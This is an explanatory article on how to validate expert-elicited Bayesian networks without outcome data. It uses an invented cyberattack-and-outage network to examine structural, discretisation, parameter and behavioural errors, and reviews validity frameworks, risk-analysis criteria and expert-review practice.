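# Validating Expert-Built Bayesian Networks When Outcome Data Are Scarce

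## What is an expert-built Bayesian network, and where can it go wrong?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A computer can use the diagram and tables to calculate how likely any combination of events is, and how that likelihood changes when new information arrives. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the theory in a 1988 textbook, and modellers have since applied it in medicine, law, engineering, surveillance and environmental management.

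In an expert-built Bayesian network, the arrows and numbers come from people who know the field rather than from a large dataset, usually because the events that matter are too rare, too new or too poorly recorded for a dataset to exist. This makes the network hard to check. A weather forecaster can compare last month's forecasts with last month's weather, but someone who models a disaster that strikes once in fifty years, or has never struck, has almost nothing to compare the model with. Modelers therefore have to use other tests, and to judge how useful those tests are, they need to know what a network consists of and how it can fail.

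### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a parent to its child, usually from a cause to an effect. The arrows may not form a loop. Every node has a short list of possible states, such as "high" and "low", and dividing a variable into these states is called discretisation. A node without parents needs only a probability for each state. A node with parents needs a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities in a separate row for every combination of its parents' states.

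The network below models the risk of a serious cyberattack and a major outage at an organisation that runs an online service. The network and its numbers are invented for illustration. C is the AI capability of attackers, D is the state of the organisation's defences, A is whether a serious attack occurs within a year, and O is whether a major outage occurs in that year. Arrows run from C to A, from A to O, and from D to O.

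| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| C is high | none | 0.3 |
| D is strong | none | 0.6 |
| A occurs | C is high | 0.5 |
| A occurs | C is low | 0.1 |
| O occurs | attack, weak defences | 0.2 |
| O occurs | attack, strong defences | 0.02 |
| O occurs | no attack, any defences | 0 |

The arrows that are absent matter as much as those that are present. With no arrow or other path of influence between C and D, the network treats capability and defences as independent. With no arrow from C straight to O, capability affects outages only by way of attacks. The general rule is that a node, once the states of its parents are known, is independent of everything that does not descend from it. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) gives the equivalent statement in terms of probabilities: the joint probability of all the variables is the product of each one's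 probability given its parents. Here that means

P(C, D, A, O) = P(C) × P(D) × P(A | C) × P(O | A, D),

where the vertical bar reads "given". The chance that capability is high, defences are weak, an attack comes and an outage follows is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.012. Three other combinations also contain an outage, with probabilities 0.0018, 0.0056 and 0.00084, and the four add up to 0.02024.

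A shorter calculation gives the same figure. The chance of an attack is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The chance of an outage given an attack is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.092. Multiplying them gives P(O) = 0.22 × 0.092, or about 2% a year.

An analyst can also use the network to infer causes from effects. Suppose an attack occurs. The probability of high capability and an attack together is 0.15, and the overall probability of an attack is 0.22, so the probability of high capability rises from 0.3 to 0.15 / 0.22, or about 0.68. The chance of an outage rises to 9.2%. The probability of strong defences stays at 0.6, because in this network an attack alone gives no information about defences.

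### Where the structure and the numbers come from

With enough data, a modeller could fill in the tables without an expert, by counting how often the child took each state under each combination of parent states. But every row needs its own observations. If the invented numbers were true, a single organisation would see an attack against strong defences in about 13 years out of 100, and an outage in one in fifty of those years, so it would average one such outage in roughly 380 years of records.

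Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, list volcanology, maritime accident prevention and cyber security among the fields where suitable data often do not exist. They add that learning a network's arrows from data takes even more observations than learning its probabilities. In one review they cite, of environmental risk networks, 18 of 69 models relied on expert judgement with no learning from data. In another, of ecosystem services networks, 13 of 44 did, and 8 were purely data-driven. The published literature usually doesn't fill the gap either, because research reports hardly ever contain the particular conditional probabilities that a network requires, as Renooij (2001) observes in *Probability elicitation for belief networks*.

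Elicitation, the structured questioning of experts, normally has two stages. The experts and the modeller first discuss which variables matter, what states they can take and which arrows to draw. The experts then supply the probabilities. Renooij recommends training experts on events whose frequencies are known, wording the questions so that the conditions are unmistakable, and stopping after an hour. When several experts take part, a protocol limits their influence on one another. In the Delphi method, they answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's responses in between. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, a facilitator leads a discussion before anyone gives estimates and steers the group towards consensus. Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert makes a private estimate, discusses it with the others and may privately revise it.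 The organisers then combine the final answers mathematically.

No protocol reduces the number of questions. For each combination of its parents' states, a node's table needs one fewer probability than the node has states. The outage node therefore needs 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 probabilities. With five parents of three states each, and three states of its own, it would need 3⁵ × 2 = 486. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*, warn that experts asked for so many probabilities tire and become more prone to bias. Modellers therefore often ask only about the effect of each parent separately and calculate the rest with a formula. One popular formula, the noisy-OR, treats each parent as a cause that can bring about the event by itself. It would be wrong for the outage node, because weak defences do not cause an outage without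 an attack.

Some builders now put the questions to a language model instead of a panel. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) did so for a network of customers' intentions regarding Ayurvedic care, then tested eleven predictions drawn from theories of health behaviour. Seven held, which the paper offers as evidence that the tables are neither random nor systematically biased. This is fair evidence that the tables aren't random, but it is doubtful evidence that they are unbiased, because a language model trained on the same theories could reproduce their predictions whether or not they fit these customers.

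### Four places where error can enter

Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, addressed the problem while building a network that models how long arriving passengers take to pass through Australian airports. They locate the uncertainty in a network's structure, discretisation, parameters (the numbers in the tables) and resulting behaviour, and the outage network can go wrong in all four.

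The network's structure treats capability and defences as independent. Suppose that the AI progress that strengthens attackers also makes existing defences obsolete, so that defences are strong with probability 0.25 when capability is high and 0.75 when it is low. The overall probability of strong defences is still 0.6, and no other number has changed, but the yearly chance of an outage rises from 2.0% to 2.8% because weak defences now tend to coincide with attacks. An expert who checked the original numbers one at a time would find nothing to correct, because the mistake is a missing arrow from capability to defences.

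Errors from discretisation are harder to notice. Suppose the builders narrow the definition of "high" capability to cover fewer attackers, so that its probability drops from 0.3 to 0.2. The attack probabilities, 0.5 for high capability and 0.1 otherwise, no longer fit the redefined groups. If the builders leave them unchanged, the computed chance of an attack falls from 0.22 to 0.18 although nothing in the world has changed. *Discretisation Effects in Naive Bayesian Networks* (Bertens, van der Gaag and Renooij, 2012) shows the same dependence on category boundaries in a network that classifies breast lesions from mammograms. Moving the age that divides younger from older patients changes every entry in the table for age, and therefore the computed probability that a lesion is benign.

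A node can also have too few states. The attack node records only whether an attack occurred, so a year with three attacks is treated the same as a year with one. If attacks succeeded or failed independently for a given level of defence, the probability of an outage in a year with three attacks would be 0.23 rather than 0.092.

The parameters can also be wrong. Experts find probabilities near 0% and 100% the hardest to judge, and Renooij reports that overconfidence is worst there. The 0.02 for an attack on strong defences is one example. Few people have seen enough attacks on well-defended services to tell 0.02 from 0.10. If the true value were 0.10, the yearly chance of an outage would be 3.1%, about 50% higher than the network's figure.

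Behaviour is what the finished network does when someone enters evidence, and it can look wrong even where each part looked right. Suppose an attack has occurred and the analyst wants to know whether the attackers were highly capable. The outage network gives a 68% probability that they were, whether the attack caused an outage or the defences held. Most security analysts would object, since a successful attack is some evidence of a skilled attacker. The two figures are the same because of the missing arrow between capability and defences. With the arrow in place and the probabilities supposed above, they become 84% after an outage and 66% after a failed attack. Pitchforth and Mengersen advise testing structure, discretisation and parameters before behaviour, because behaviour depends on the other three. That order is sensible, but this case also shows that testing behaviour can expose a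 fault that reading the tables would miss.

### Correct arithmetic on wrong inputs

None of these faults would stop the software from calculating correctly. In *BARD*, Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) describe a system that guides groups of analysts through building a network, and they count it a strength of Bayesian networks that the software derives the consequences of its inputs without error or bias. This is a real benefit, because people are bad at such calculations unaided, but it guarantees a correct answer only if the arrows, the tables and the evidence are correct.

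In their training exercise, a swimmer called Sam faces a drugs test, and the tribunal convicts only if the probability that he cheated reaches 98%. That probability starts at 1% for swimmers. One positive sample raises it to about 32%, and a second raises it to about 96%. The tribunal then learns that Sam was taking an approved medicine that can cause a positive result, and the probability falls to 49%. The network can make this last update only because its builders included a node for the medicine. If they hadn't known about the medicine, the arithmetic would still have been correct, but the probability would have stayed at about 96%.

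### Verification, reliability and validity

"Checking" a model can mean different things. One is verification, which NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines as determining how far a model complies with its requirements and specifications. If the modeller enters the two states of C in the wrong order, high capability gets a probability of 0.7 instead of the experts' 0.3. The probabilities still sum to one, and the software runs and gives a 3.5% chance of an outage. Comparing the tables with the experts' answer sheets or repeating the sum by hand would catch the error, but neither check would show whether 0.3 was a good answer.

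Reliability is the degree to which repeating the elicitation gives the same result. If the expert who put the chance of an attack under high capability at 0.5 says 0.2 a month later, the yearly chance of an outage drops from 2.0% to 1.2%, so the earlier figure depended heavily on when the expert was asked. Asking every question twice is impractical in a large network. Renooij describes a quicker check, in which the expert compares a variable's probabilities under several conditions side by side and considers whether they differ in the expected way. Consistent answers are useful but can still be false. For example, three experts who learned about attacks from the same few incidents may agree closely and all be wrong.

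Validity, which comes in several kinds, is the degree to which the network describes the system it is meant to describe. Pitchforth and Mengersen apply this definition to both the output and the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism matters in practice because errors in it can cancel and leave the output correct. For example, attacks might really be half as likely as the outage network assumes, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.05, but twice as likely to cause an outage, with probabilities of 0.4 against weak defences and 0.04 against strong ones. The true yearly chance of an outage would then be 0.11 × 0.184, or about 2%, which is the same as the network gives, so even centuries of outage records would not reveal the errors.

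Whether this error matters depends on the use. NASA's definition of validation therefore refers to the model's intended uses, and the National Academies point out that a model may be accurate for one quantity and inaccurate for another. The error would not harm an organisation that used the outage network only to set its annual insurance budget, but an organisation that used it during an attack would get a 9% chance of an outage when the real chance was 18%.

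## Which kinds of validity can be tested without outcome data?

Pitchforth and Mengersen distinguish seven kinds of validity. Modellers can test six of them without outcome data, and the seventh, predictive validity, has a weaker form that doesn't require outcome data either. Judging how strongly a passed test supports the network is much harder.

Pitchforth and Mengersen's framework grew out of their airport network. Managers and operational staff at the Australian Customs and Border Protection Service supplied the knowledge for the network, which the agency wanted to use to make performance reports more informative. Because airports are critical infrastructure, both the experts and the modellers needed reasons to trust it. Modellers usually compared a network with data or, if they had none, asked the experts who had built it whether they agreed with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen consider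 asking the experts necessary but not sufficient, and add that even a good fit to data covers only part of validity.

They assume that a "true" model of the system, or a set of acceptable true models, exists but cannot be observed. Every test therefore compares the network with a substitute, such as the published literature, expert expectations, another network, or a hypothesis about how the system would behave.

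Allowing several acceptable models is sensible because a network's states are partly a matter of choice. One modeller might divide attackers' capability into two levels and another into four, and both networks could be sound. But this also makes it harder to show that a network has failed, because when it differs from its substitute, the builder can reply that both are acceptable.

### The seven types and their order

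The table gives one question for each type, in shortened form, and the substitute that the test relies on.

| Type of validity | One question | Substitute for the true model |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit within an appropriate part of the literature? | Research on the subject and its neighbours |
| Face | Does the structure look as experts would predict? | Experts' expectations |
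| Content | Does the structure contain all the relevant factors and relationships, and only those? | Factors known from experts and the literature |
| Concurrent | Do the probabilities match those in the same part of a related network? | Part of a related network, preferably built from data |
| Convergent | How similar is the structure to models of similar systems? | Models from neighbouring subjects |
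| Discriminant | How different is the structure from models of unrelated systems? | Models from distant subjects |
| Predictive | Does the network behave as it should under extreme conditions? | The real system, or a hypothesis about it |

The full list has 24 questions, because Pitchforth and Mengersen apply the types separately to structure, discretisation, parameters and behaviour. Face validity, for example, becomes three questions, on whether the arrows, the states and the probabilities each match what experts expect. They recommend this division because reviewers often judge a whole network at once and learn less that way. Not every type is applied to every part, as nomological validity applies to the subject as a whole and behaviour comes up almost entirely under predictive validity. Only two questions plainly require someone to observe the real system: whether the network's behaviour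 predicts the system's, and whether qualitative features of that behaviour also appear in the system.

The recommended order begins with nomological validity, which supplies the models for later comparisons, and ends with predictive validity, which requires a finished network that the modeller can run. Checking structure before parameters can also save experts' time. If a reviewer of the outage network adds the missing arrow from capability to defences, the single probability of strong defences, 0.6, must be replaced by two, one for each level of capability, and any hours experts had spent refining the 0.6 would be wasted.

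No single test can settle whether a network is valid. Pitchforth and Mengersen call validity "a question of additive strength" and advise modellers to weigh the evidence from all the tests together. That is reasonable, but each further test adds evidence only if it can fail when the others pass. Suppose a sound network passes any given test 90% of the time and an unsound one passes 60% of the time. If a network starts with a 50% chance of being sound, one pass raises that chance to 60%, and five independent passes raise it to 88%. But if the same panel judges all five tests, and its approval on one guarantees its approval on the rest, five passes raise the chance only to 60%.

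In a similar case, Caley, O'Leary and colleagues, including Mengersen, built a network to rate the expertise of taxonomists, the biologists who describe and name species (*What is an expert?*, 2013). They assessed nomological, face, content, convergent and discriminant validity by showing the network's structure to four senior taxonomists, who raised no concerns. The statisticians assessed concurrent validity themselves while they filled in the tables.

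To test predictive validity, the team invented seven taxonomists at different career stages and checked that the network rated them sensibly. One, the "world's best", scored 10 out of 10 on all eighteen inputs. Because the network weights and combines its inputs, any positive weights would have put this person at the top. Specialists in statistics and systems modelling then reviewed the whole validation. The paper covers all seven types of validity, but it has far fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence.

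### Nomological validity

"Nomological" comes from the Greek for law. In *Construct validity in psychological tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used "nomological network" for the laws that connect a trait such as anxiety to other traits and to things a researcher can observe. Pitchforth and Mengersen use the word more loosely, and say a model has nomological validity if its subject fits within a wider field established in the literature.

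To test it, the modeller maps the literature and decides which themes are close to the network and which are far from it. The airport network belongs with research on terminals, security and how people find their way through buildings, and with other models of complex systems. If a network fits nowhere, its builders must argue that it lies outside all current research. Pitchforth and Mengersen expect this to be very rare and suggest advanced physics as a field where it might happen.

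A map for the outage network would include research on attackers, security controls and the reliability of online services. The reliability research covers outages caused by software faults and operators' mistakes, but the network assigns zero probability to an outage without an attack. The modeller would still have to find a better figure than zero, but could look for one in the reliability research.

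The map also determines which models the network is compared with in later tests. Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest comparing the airport network with a model of cargo processing at a seaport to test convergent validity, and with a model of students' progress through school to test discriminant validity. Whoever draws the map decides which models count as near or far, and lenient choices make the later tests easier to pass.

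Nomological validity alone is weak evidence. It shows that other researchers have thought about the subject in similar terms, but they may share a mistake. It also counts against any network on a new subject, even a good one. An event that has never happened may have hardly any literature, and in that case the lack of related work reflects missing research, not a flaw in the network.

### Does the analogy with psychological tests hold?

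Psychologists faced a similar problem long before network builders. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so an intelligence test has no true scores to match. Psychologists instead check whether the scores relate to other measurements in the way they would expect intelligence to. Pitchforth and Mengersen trace this approach to Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote about four types of validity. They take their seven types from a later version by the methodologist William Trochim (2001).

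The analogy with psychological testing has a serious weakness, because the correlations psychologists use depend on having many people who differ from one another, whereas a network usually describes one system. For example, a psychologist can give an intelligence test to 200 pupils and correlate their scores with their school grades. A high correlation supports convergent validity, and a low correlation with something unrelated, perhaps sociability, supports discriminant validity. Someone comparing the airport network with a seaport network can't calculate a correlation and can only judge how alike the two look.

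Two networks may have similar designs only because one modeller copied the other, so the similarity alone doesn't show that either network is valid. By contrast, if two intelligence tests share no questions but still rank pupils in nearly the same order, the agreement would be hard to explain unless the tests measured something in common.

Discriminant validity loses the most usefulness when it is carried over from psychology to Bayesian networks. Psychologists have good reason to suspect that an intelligence test actually measures reading speed, and comparing its scores with reading scores can confirm this. Hardly anyone suspects that a network built to model an airport actually describes a school, so showing that it differs from a school network rules out very little.

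Pitchforth and Mengersen recognise part of the problem. They write that judging a complex model differs enough from judging the score for a single trait to require ideas from other fields. They think the analogy fits the parameters best, because an expert's probability resembles a score that expresses a belief. Methods from psychology can help show whether experts give these probabilities consistently, but that is a test of reliability rather than validity.

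The analogy is closer when one network is used for many cases. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support* (2023) describes a network that helps clinicians recognise serious spinal disease, and its developers could run it on a series of patients whose outcomes they knew. Similarly, if 200 organisations used the outage network, a researcher could check whether those with high computed risks also paid high insurance premiums.

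The airport, the framework's first example, was an easier case than a rare disaster or an event that has never occurred. The network's builders lacked a dataset, but as with the spinal clinic, data could be collected there, since passengers arrive every day. In *Processing passengers efficiently*, Pitchforth, Wu and colleagues (2015) later analysed how long international passengers took to pass through.

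### Tests from system dynamics

System dynamics is a closer precedent. Its practitioners simulate a single system, such as a company or a city, as quantities that accumulate, drain and feed back on one another. In 1980, Jay Forrester, the field's founder, and Peter Senge published tests for building confidence in such models, and Yaman Barlas reviewed the field's methods in 1996. Like Pitchforth and Mengersen, these modellers cared about mechanism as well as output.

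Pitchforth and Mengersen list eight tests from Barlas's review and explain how they fit the categories of validity used in psychology. They classify comparing parameters with outside knowledge as a form of concurrent validity. They place a "Turing test", in which experts try to pick the elicited model out of a set of plausible alternatives, under discriminant validity. Four of the tests, including the extreme-condition and sensitivity tests, concern behaviour and so belong to predictive validity.

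Some of these tests take on a different meaning when applied to a Bayesian network. In system dynamics, "dimensional consistency" means that both sides of an equation have the same units. Pitchforth and Mengersen reinterpret it as a check that a node's states cover every possibility. A node with the states "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" fails because it has no state for exactly twelve. This is a useful check of discretisation, but it has little in common with the system dynamics test.

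A system dynamics model also produces curves over time, so a modeller can check whether it overshoots or oscillates as the real system does. The outage network has fewer features to compare with reality, because it gives probabilities for a single year and contains no feedback. An organisation might well strengthen its defences the year after an attack, for example, but the network cannot represent this.

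### Other definitions of a valid model

Mahoney and Laskey (1996), in *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks*, consider a system valid to the extent that it meets the operational need behind it. By this standard, an outage network whose errors cancel out could be valid for setting an insurance budget, although it would fail Pitchforth and Mengersen's definition, which includes the mechanism. The standard suits a decision maker, but a network may have to be in use before anyone can apply it. Mahoney and Laskey wrote that testing against operational need was not yet feasible for their own networks, which they were building to help military analysts work out what kind of unit had been observed, how long it would stay and where it would go next.

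They carried out three other evaluations in the meantime. Experts reviewed all of a network's definitions and probabilities together, looked at rankings of which evidence most affected its conclusions, and judged its answers to invented scenarios. The rankings exposed inconsistencies, which the team corrected. Mahoney and Laskey insist that evaluators should look for problems on which the system fails rather than try to show that it works.

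Scenarios can cover only a tiny part of a large network. Mahoney and Laskey's models had about 50 variables each, and 50 variables with two states each have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Mahoney and Laskey therefore recommend a mixture of typical, infrequent and unanticipated cases, but warn that experts may find the unusual ones hard to judge.

Risk analysts disagree about what a probability must match to be valid. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) quotes two of the four validity criteria that Aven and Heide proposed in 2009. Under V1, a risk figure is valid to the degree that it is accurate compared with the true risk. Under V2, it is valid if it adequately describes the assessor's uncertainty. The outage network's figure of 2% a year fails V1 if outages occur at a substantially different rate, but it still satisfies V2 if it faithfully expresses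 what the experts believe.

Testing V2 requires no outage records, but it establishes much less than testing V1, because a badly informed expert can pass by honestly reporting their opinion. However, V1 may be unattainable. Rae and colleagues report that Aven and Heide concluded that traditional risk analyses were unlikely to meet it in practice.

Rosqvist (2010), in *On the validation of risk analysis*, partly agreed with Aven and Heide but suggested reading their criteria differently for systems in which accidents are unlikely but severe. Rosqvist argues that the key to validation is the mental model an expert uses when assessing a probability. If so, a reviewer should ask why the expert put the chance of an outage at 0.02 when defences are strong. The reviewer can then examine the expert's reasoning, such as "I have seen the backup system work", which the number alone doesn't show.

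Rae and colleagues address this question by examining the claims people make for quantitative risk assessment. They conclude that the strongest claim, that the overall risk figure is accurate enough to support decisions, is false. Their main evidence comes from benchmark exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plants from the same source data. The teams' estimates of how likely a gas release was to kill civilians commonly differed by a factor of more than a thousand, and sometimes by a factor of a million. When estimates of one quantity differ that much, most of them must be badly wrong. The teams chose their own methods, so the exercises do not show how closely two teams would agree if both built Bayesian networks.

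Rae and colleagues treat usefulness separately from accuracy. Trying to quantify a risk might make a system safer even if the resulting estimate is wrong, for example by revealing where the analysts know too little. They consider it plausible that quantification improves safety more than cheaper, unquantified analysis does, but they found no controlled test of this.

They also propose a maturity model, which ranks risk assessments by their flaws. At level one, the report omits so much that nobody could reconstruct the analysis. At level two, the flaws outweigh the uncertainty the analysts set out to measure, perhaps because they ignored human error or software. At level three, the flaws are about as large as that uncertainty. At level four, competent people can disagree only about matters that existing knowledge cannot settle. The model also includes an ideal level, which no assessment can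 reach.

An assessment qualifies for a level only if it has none of the flaws in the levels below. The outage network includes no cause of outages except attacks. This is a level-two flaw unless its builders openly exclude other causes from its scope, and a network with this flaw stays at level two however many experts approve of the rest. Under Pitchforth and Mengersen's rule, by contrast, experts' approval of the other parts would count in the network's favour.

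The stricter rule suits networks better, because one bad assumption can ruin the output. Rae and colleagues describe a mechanical containment system for which analysts calculated a failure probability of 10⁻⁷². The analysts had assumed that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, and twelve independent one-in-a-million chances multiply to 10⁻⁷². Agreement about the individual bolts would not make that figure credible. The maturity model has not been validated either. Its levels reflect its creators' judgement of which flaws matter most, and they describe it as a hypothesis that needs evaluation.

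In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) reviewed the literature and found that researchers had given validity little attention, considering how widely industry uses such analyses. They discuss three practical checks. A reality check compares the analysis with operating experience at similar installations. A benchmark exercise compares it with a parallel analysis of the same installation. In peer review, technical experts examine the result.

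Rae and colleagues collected studies that give some idea of how well these checks work. Suokas and Pyy compared hazard analyses for several chemical plants with the plants' accident and incident records over the following years, and found significant gaps in the analyses. This reality check worked only because accidents or incidents had happened at the plants. Benchmark exercises have revealed enormous disagreements between teams without showing which team was right. Rae and colleagues found limited evidence that peer review catches flaws, although all the industry guidance they examined relies on it.

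### What modellers do in practice

Most published networks have not gone through anything close to the full set of tests. In *Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment*, Kaikkonen, Parviainen and colleagues (2020) reviewed 72 networks from papers published since 2004. The most common validation method was comparison with existing models, followed by sensitivity analysis and cross-validation. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an input changes. Cross-validation requires data, because the modeller fits the network to part of a dataset and tests it on the rest.

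Sensitivity analysis was used for validation less often than the figures suggest. Kaikkonen and colleagues found that most studies used it to identify the main factors behind a risk, not to check the model. The calculation is the same in both cases, but it tests the model only when someone compares the resulting ranking with an expectation that did not come from the network.

A high proportion of the 72 studies did not validate their networks, and many that had relied on experts or stakeholders to build the network reported no check of its final logic. More than 30% did not explain how they chose the states of their variables, so readers could not assess the discretisation. Only two studies reported that the network was already in use, so there was little opportunity to apply Mahoney and Laskey's test of operational need.

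*Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* (Barons, Hanea and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a more recent sample of 15 papers. Roughly 80% described a sensitivity analysis, but fewer than 60% described validation or verification. Experts had helped build about two thirds of the structures, yet almost none of the papers adequately described experts evaluating the finished network. The percentages are only a rough guide because the sample is small and Barons and colleagues had also used five of the papers to design the checklist they were testing.

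Pitchforth and Mengersen had promised a practical demonstration of their framework, and Pitchforth, Wu and Mengersen (2014) provided one in *Applying a validation framework to a working airport terminal model*. Others have used the framework selectively. *Systems Modelling of the Socio-Technical Aspects of Residential Electricity Use* (2015) adopts its definition of validity for a network of peak electricity demand. The researchers inspected the probabilities for consistency, checked that the model behaved broadly as expected and asked industry partners to review it. These checks are worthwhile, but they leave out most of the framework. The spinal network's developers went further, using five outside experts to assess face and content validity and known cases to test predictive validity.

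Papers from the past year differ widely in what they accept as validation. In *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), three emergency specialists helped design a network for assessing casualties and then validated its logic. Pitchforth and Mengersen warn against this because experts seldom disagree with their own judgement.

*Assessing the impact of AI-enabled BIM digital twins on construction risks* (2026) avoids the problem by using five reviewers who took no part in the elicitation. It also reports that the statistical models reproduce the spread of the experts' answers. This shows that the models represent the experts' judgments faithfully (Aven and Heide's V2), but not that those judgments are right about building sites in Jordan.

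*Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) compares two ways of filling in a network's tables. It groups its limitations under construct, internal, conclusion and external validity, a scheme from software engineering research, rather than the seven types. The paper acknowledges that its reference labels were the company's own expectations, not observed outcomes. In one part of the study, the starting probabilities drew on meetings 18 and 20, while some of the choices under test came from meetings 16 and 17. Because the network used information from after those choices, the paper doesn't treat the results as a test of prediction.

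### No pass marks, no weights and overlapping types

The framework leaves modellers to decide what counts as passing. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* reports that seven of eleven predictions were upheld, and treats the whole pattern, including the failures, as face validation. It describes the rejected predictions as "interpretable rather than pathological". One of them was that a favourable attitude alone would make customers intend to seek Ayurvedic care, and the paper explains that customers also need confidence or social support. That explanation may be right, but the researchers had not set a score in advance that would have counted against the network, and the network cannot fail the test if they can reinterpret every rejected prediction as a discovery.

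A modeller can use an existing threshold. For the spinal network, the developers measured how closely the outside experts agreed with the original participants and interpreted the result on a standard scale of agreement. This is better than reporting that nobody objected, but the scale measures only agreement between people.

The framework also does not assign weights to the different kinds of validity. Pitchforth and Mengersen call face validity the weakest form but do not rank the rest. If a network passes on face and nomological validity but fails on concurrent validity, the modeller has no rule for combining the results, and two reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same evidence while both claiming to have followed the framework.

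The types also overlap. Suppose a researcher wants support for the 0.5 chance of an attack when attackers are highly capable, and finds a similar figure in a published network of cyber risk. The match could count as evidence of content validity, because the figure agrees with the literature, of concurrent validity, because it agrees with part of a related network, or of convergent validity, because that network describes a similar system. Reporting all three would make one comparison look like three separate pieces of evidence. The predictions about Ayurvedic care are also hard to classify. The paper calls them face validation, but they test how the network behaves when someone enters evidence, which Pitchforth and Mengersen place under predictive validity.

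Pitchforth and Mengersen concede much of this. They describe their framework as a starting point that is not meant to be comprehensive, and they leave formalising and quantifying many of the tests to future work. Barons and colleagues offer a checklist on which modellers state how they evaluated a network and who took part. It covers validation and verification in one question because modellers use the two words inconsistently. A reader of a completed checklist could see whether five types of validity were all judged by one panel of experts, but would still have to decide how much weight to give that panel's approval.

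## What does expert review of a network establish?

Expert review mainly tests face validity (whether the network looks right) and content validity (whether anything is missing or unnecessary). The weight a panel's approval deserves depends on who is on the panel, what they see and what the modeller asks them.

In a face review of the outage network, the modeller would first show the reviewers the nodes and arrows without any numbers, then the states, and finally the probabilities. The order matters because a reviewer who starts from a figure that seems reasonable, such as the 2% yearly chance of an outage, has little reason to look for faults such as the missing arrow from capability to defences.

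Pitchforth and Mengersen call it criterion contamination when the experts who built a network also judge it. The builders' approval shows mainly that the modeller recorded their opinions correctly, which is closer to verification than to validity. The remedy is to split the experts at the start into one group that builds the network and another that only reviews it.

A small field may not have enough experts for two groups. Pitchforth and Mengersen suggest that different experts could then build different parts of the network, or that experts could criticise their own answers as a rival would. Both are weaker safeguards than a second group. For example, an expert who doesn't know of a cause of outages won't think of it by imagining a rival's criticisms.

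### Checking content in both directions

Content review works best with a list that did not come from the network's builders. The modeller collects the factors and relationships that the literature connects with the outcome and compares them with the network. This exposes omissions, such as the software faults and operators' mistakes missing from the outage network, as well as factors and arrows that nobody else has proposed. An unfamiliar arrow may be a discovery or a mistake, so the builders should explain why they included it, though testing individual arrows requires separate methods. The modeller can also compare the network's probabilities with published figures and ask the builders to explain any large differences.

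Knowing why a factor is absent helps a reviewer judge a network. The experts who built the spinal network considered a patient's sex and smoking history as risk factors for fracture, but ranked them too low to include. They never mentioned early menopause, which is on a published list of risk factors. A reviewer who sees only the finished diagram can't tell a rejected factor from a forgotten one. *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users* (Perkins, Tai and Marsh) therefore proposes recording the relevant factors that the builders left out, along with the knowledge that supports or conflicts with the network.

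It is easy to check a node's states for gaps and overlaps, but states that pass the check can still be poorly chosen. Price, Moodley and Pillay's *Modelling uncertain adaptive decisions* describes a network of how South African sugarcane growers decide when to burn their cane before harvest. From April to November, the network counts a day's rain as drizzle up to 4 mm and as thundershowers above that, so every rainy day has exactly one state. It also assumes that cane dries quickly after a thundershower but stays damp after soft, soaking drizzle. Only someone who knows the subject would notice that a day of steady rain totalling 10 mm would count as thundershowers, although its effect on the cane might be more like that of drizzle.

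### Showing experts what their tables imply

Reading a large probability table line by line is a poor way to review it. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) looked for a better way in *Examination of Bayesian Belief Network for Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. Their network has 28 variables and helps an independent assessor judge whether the specification of a nuclear plant's safety computer is adequate. One node, the performance of the design process, has three states and five parents. Its table covers 108 combinations of the parents' states and needs 216 separate numbers.

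Littlewood and colleagues asked which two parents mattered least, fixed those two at their most favourable states, and had the expert give probabilities for the 27 combinations of the other parents' states. A formula filled in the remaining 81 combinations. For example, when designers of average competence face a moderately complex problem with inadequate resources, the formula cuts the probabilities of "OK" and "good" performance by 30% and adds the lost probability to "unsatisfactory". Expert estimates of 0.2 for unsatisfactory, 0.3 for OK and 0.5 for good would become 0.44, 0.21 and 0.35.

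The formula follows a few rules that the experts stated in words, and a reviewer can examine those rules more easily than 216 numbers. One rule is that resources make no difference when the designers' past competence is low. A reviewer might well ask whether a weak team does no worse when it is also short of staff.

To show what the whole network implied, Littlewood and colleagues then entered 15 sets of evidence, arranged roughly from least to most favourable, and plotted the resulting probabilities for the specification's safety. The probability of a bad specification should have fallen steadily along the plot, but it spiked near the start. Between the first and second sets, the manufacturer's own checks went from unsatisfactory to good and the designers' record gained one success with a similar system, yet the probability of an "awful" specification rose from 15% to 46%.

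A spike like this may come from a mistake in the tables, or it may be a real but surprising consequence of what the expert believes. The definitions of the states make the second explanation possible. "Awful" means the specification clearly has unresolved problems, while "unsatisfactory" means it seems to have problems that are hard to pin down. Better checking might make existing problems clearer, which would move probability from "unsatisfactory" to "awful". The two states together had a probability above 99% in both cases. Software could search for such reversals automatically, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that an expert looking at a plot can also notice surprises that nobody thought to write a rule for.

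The outage network can give similar feedback. In it, an attack that causes an outage lowers the probability that defences were strong from 60% to 13%. An expert who has seen several well-defended services go down might reject that figure, and would then have reason to reconsider the 0.02 chance of an outage when defences are strong and an attack occurs.

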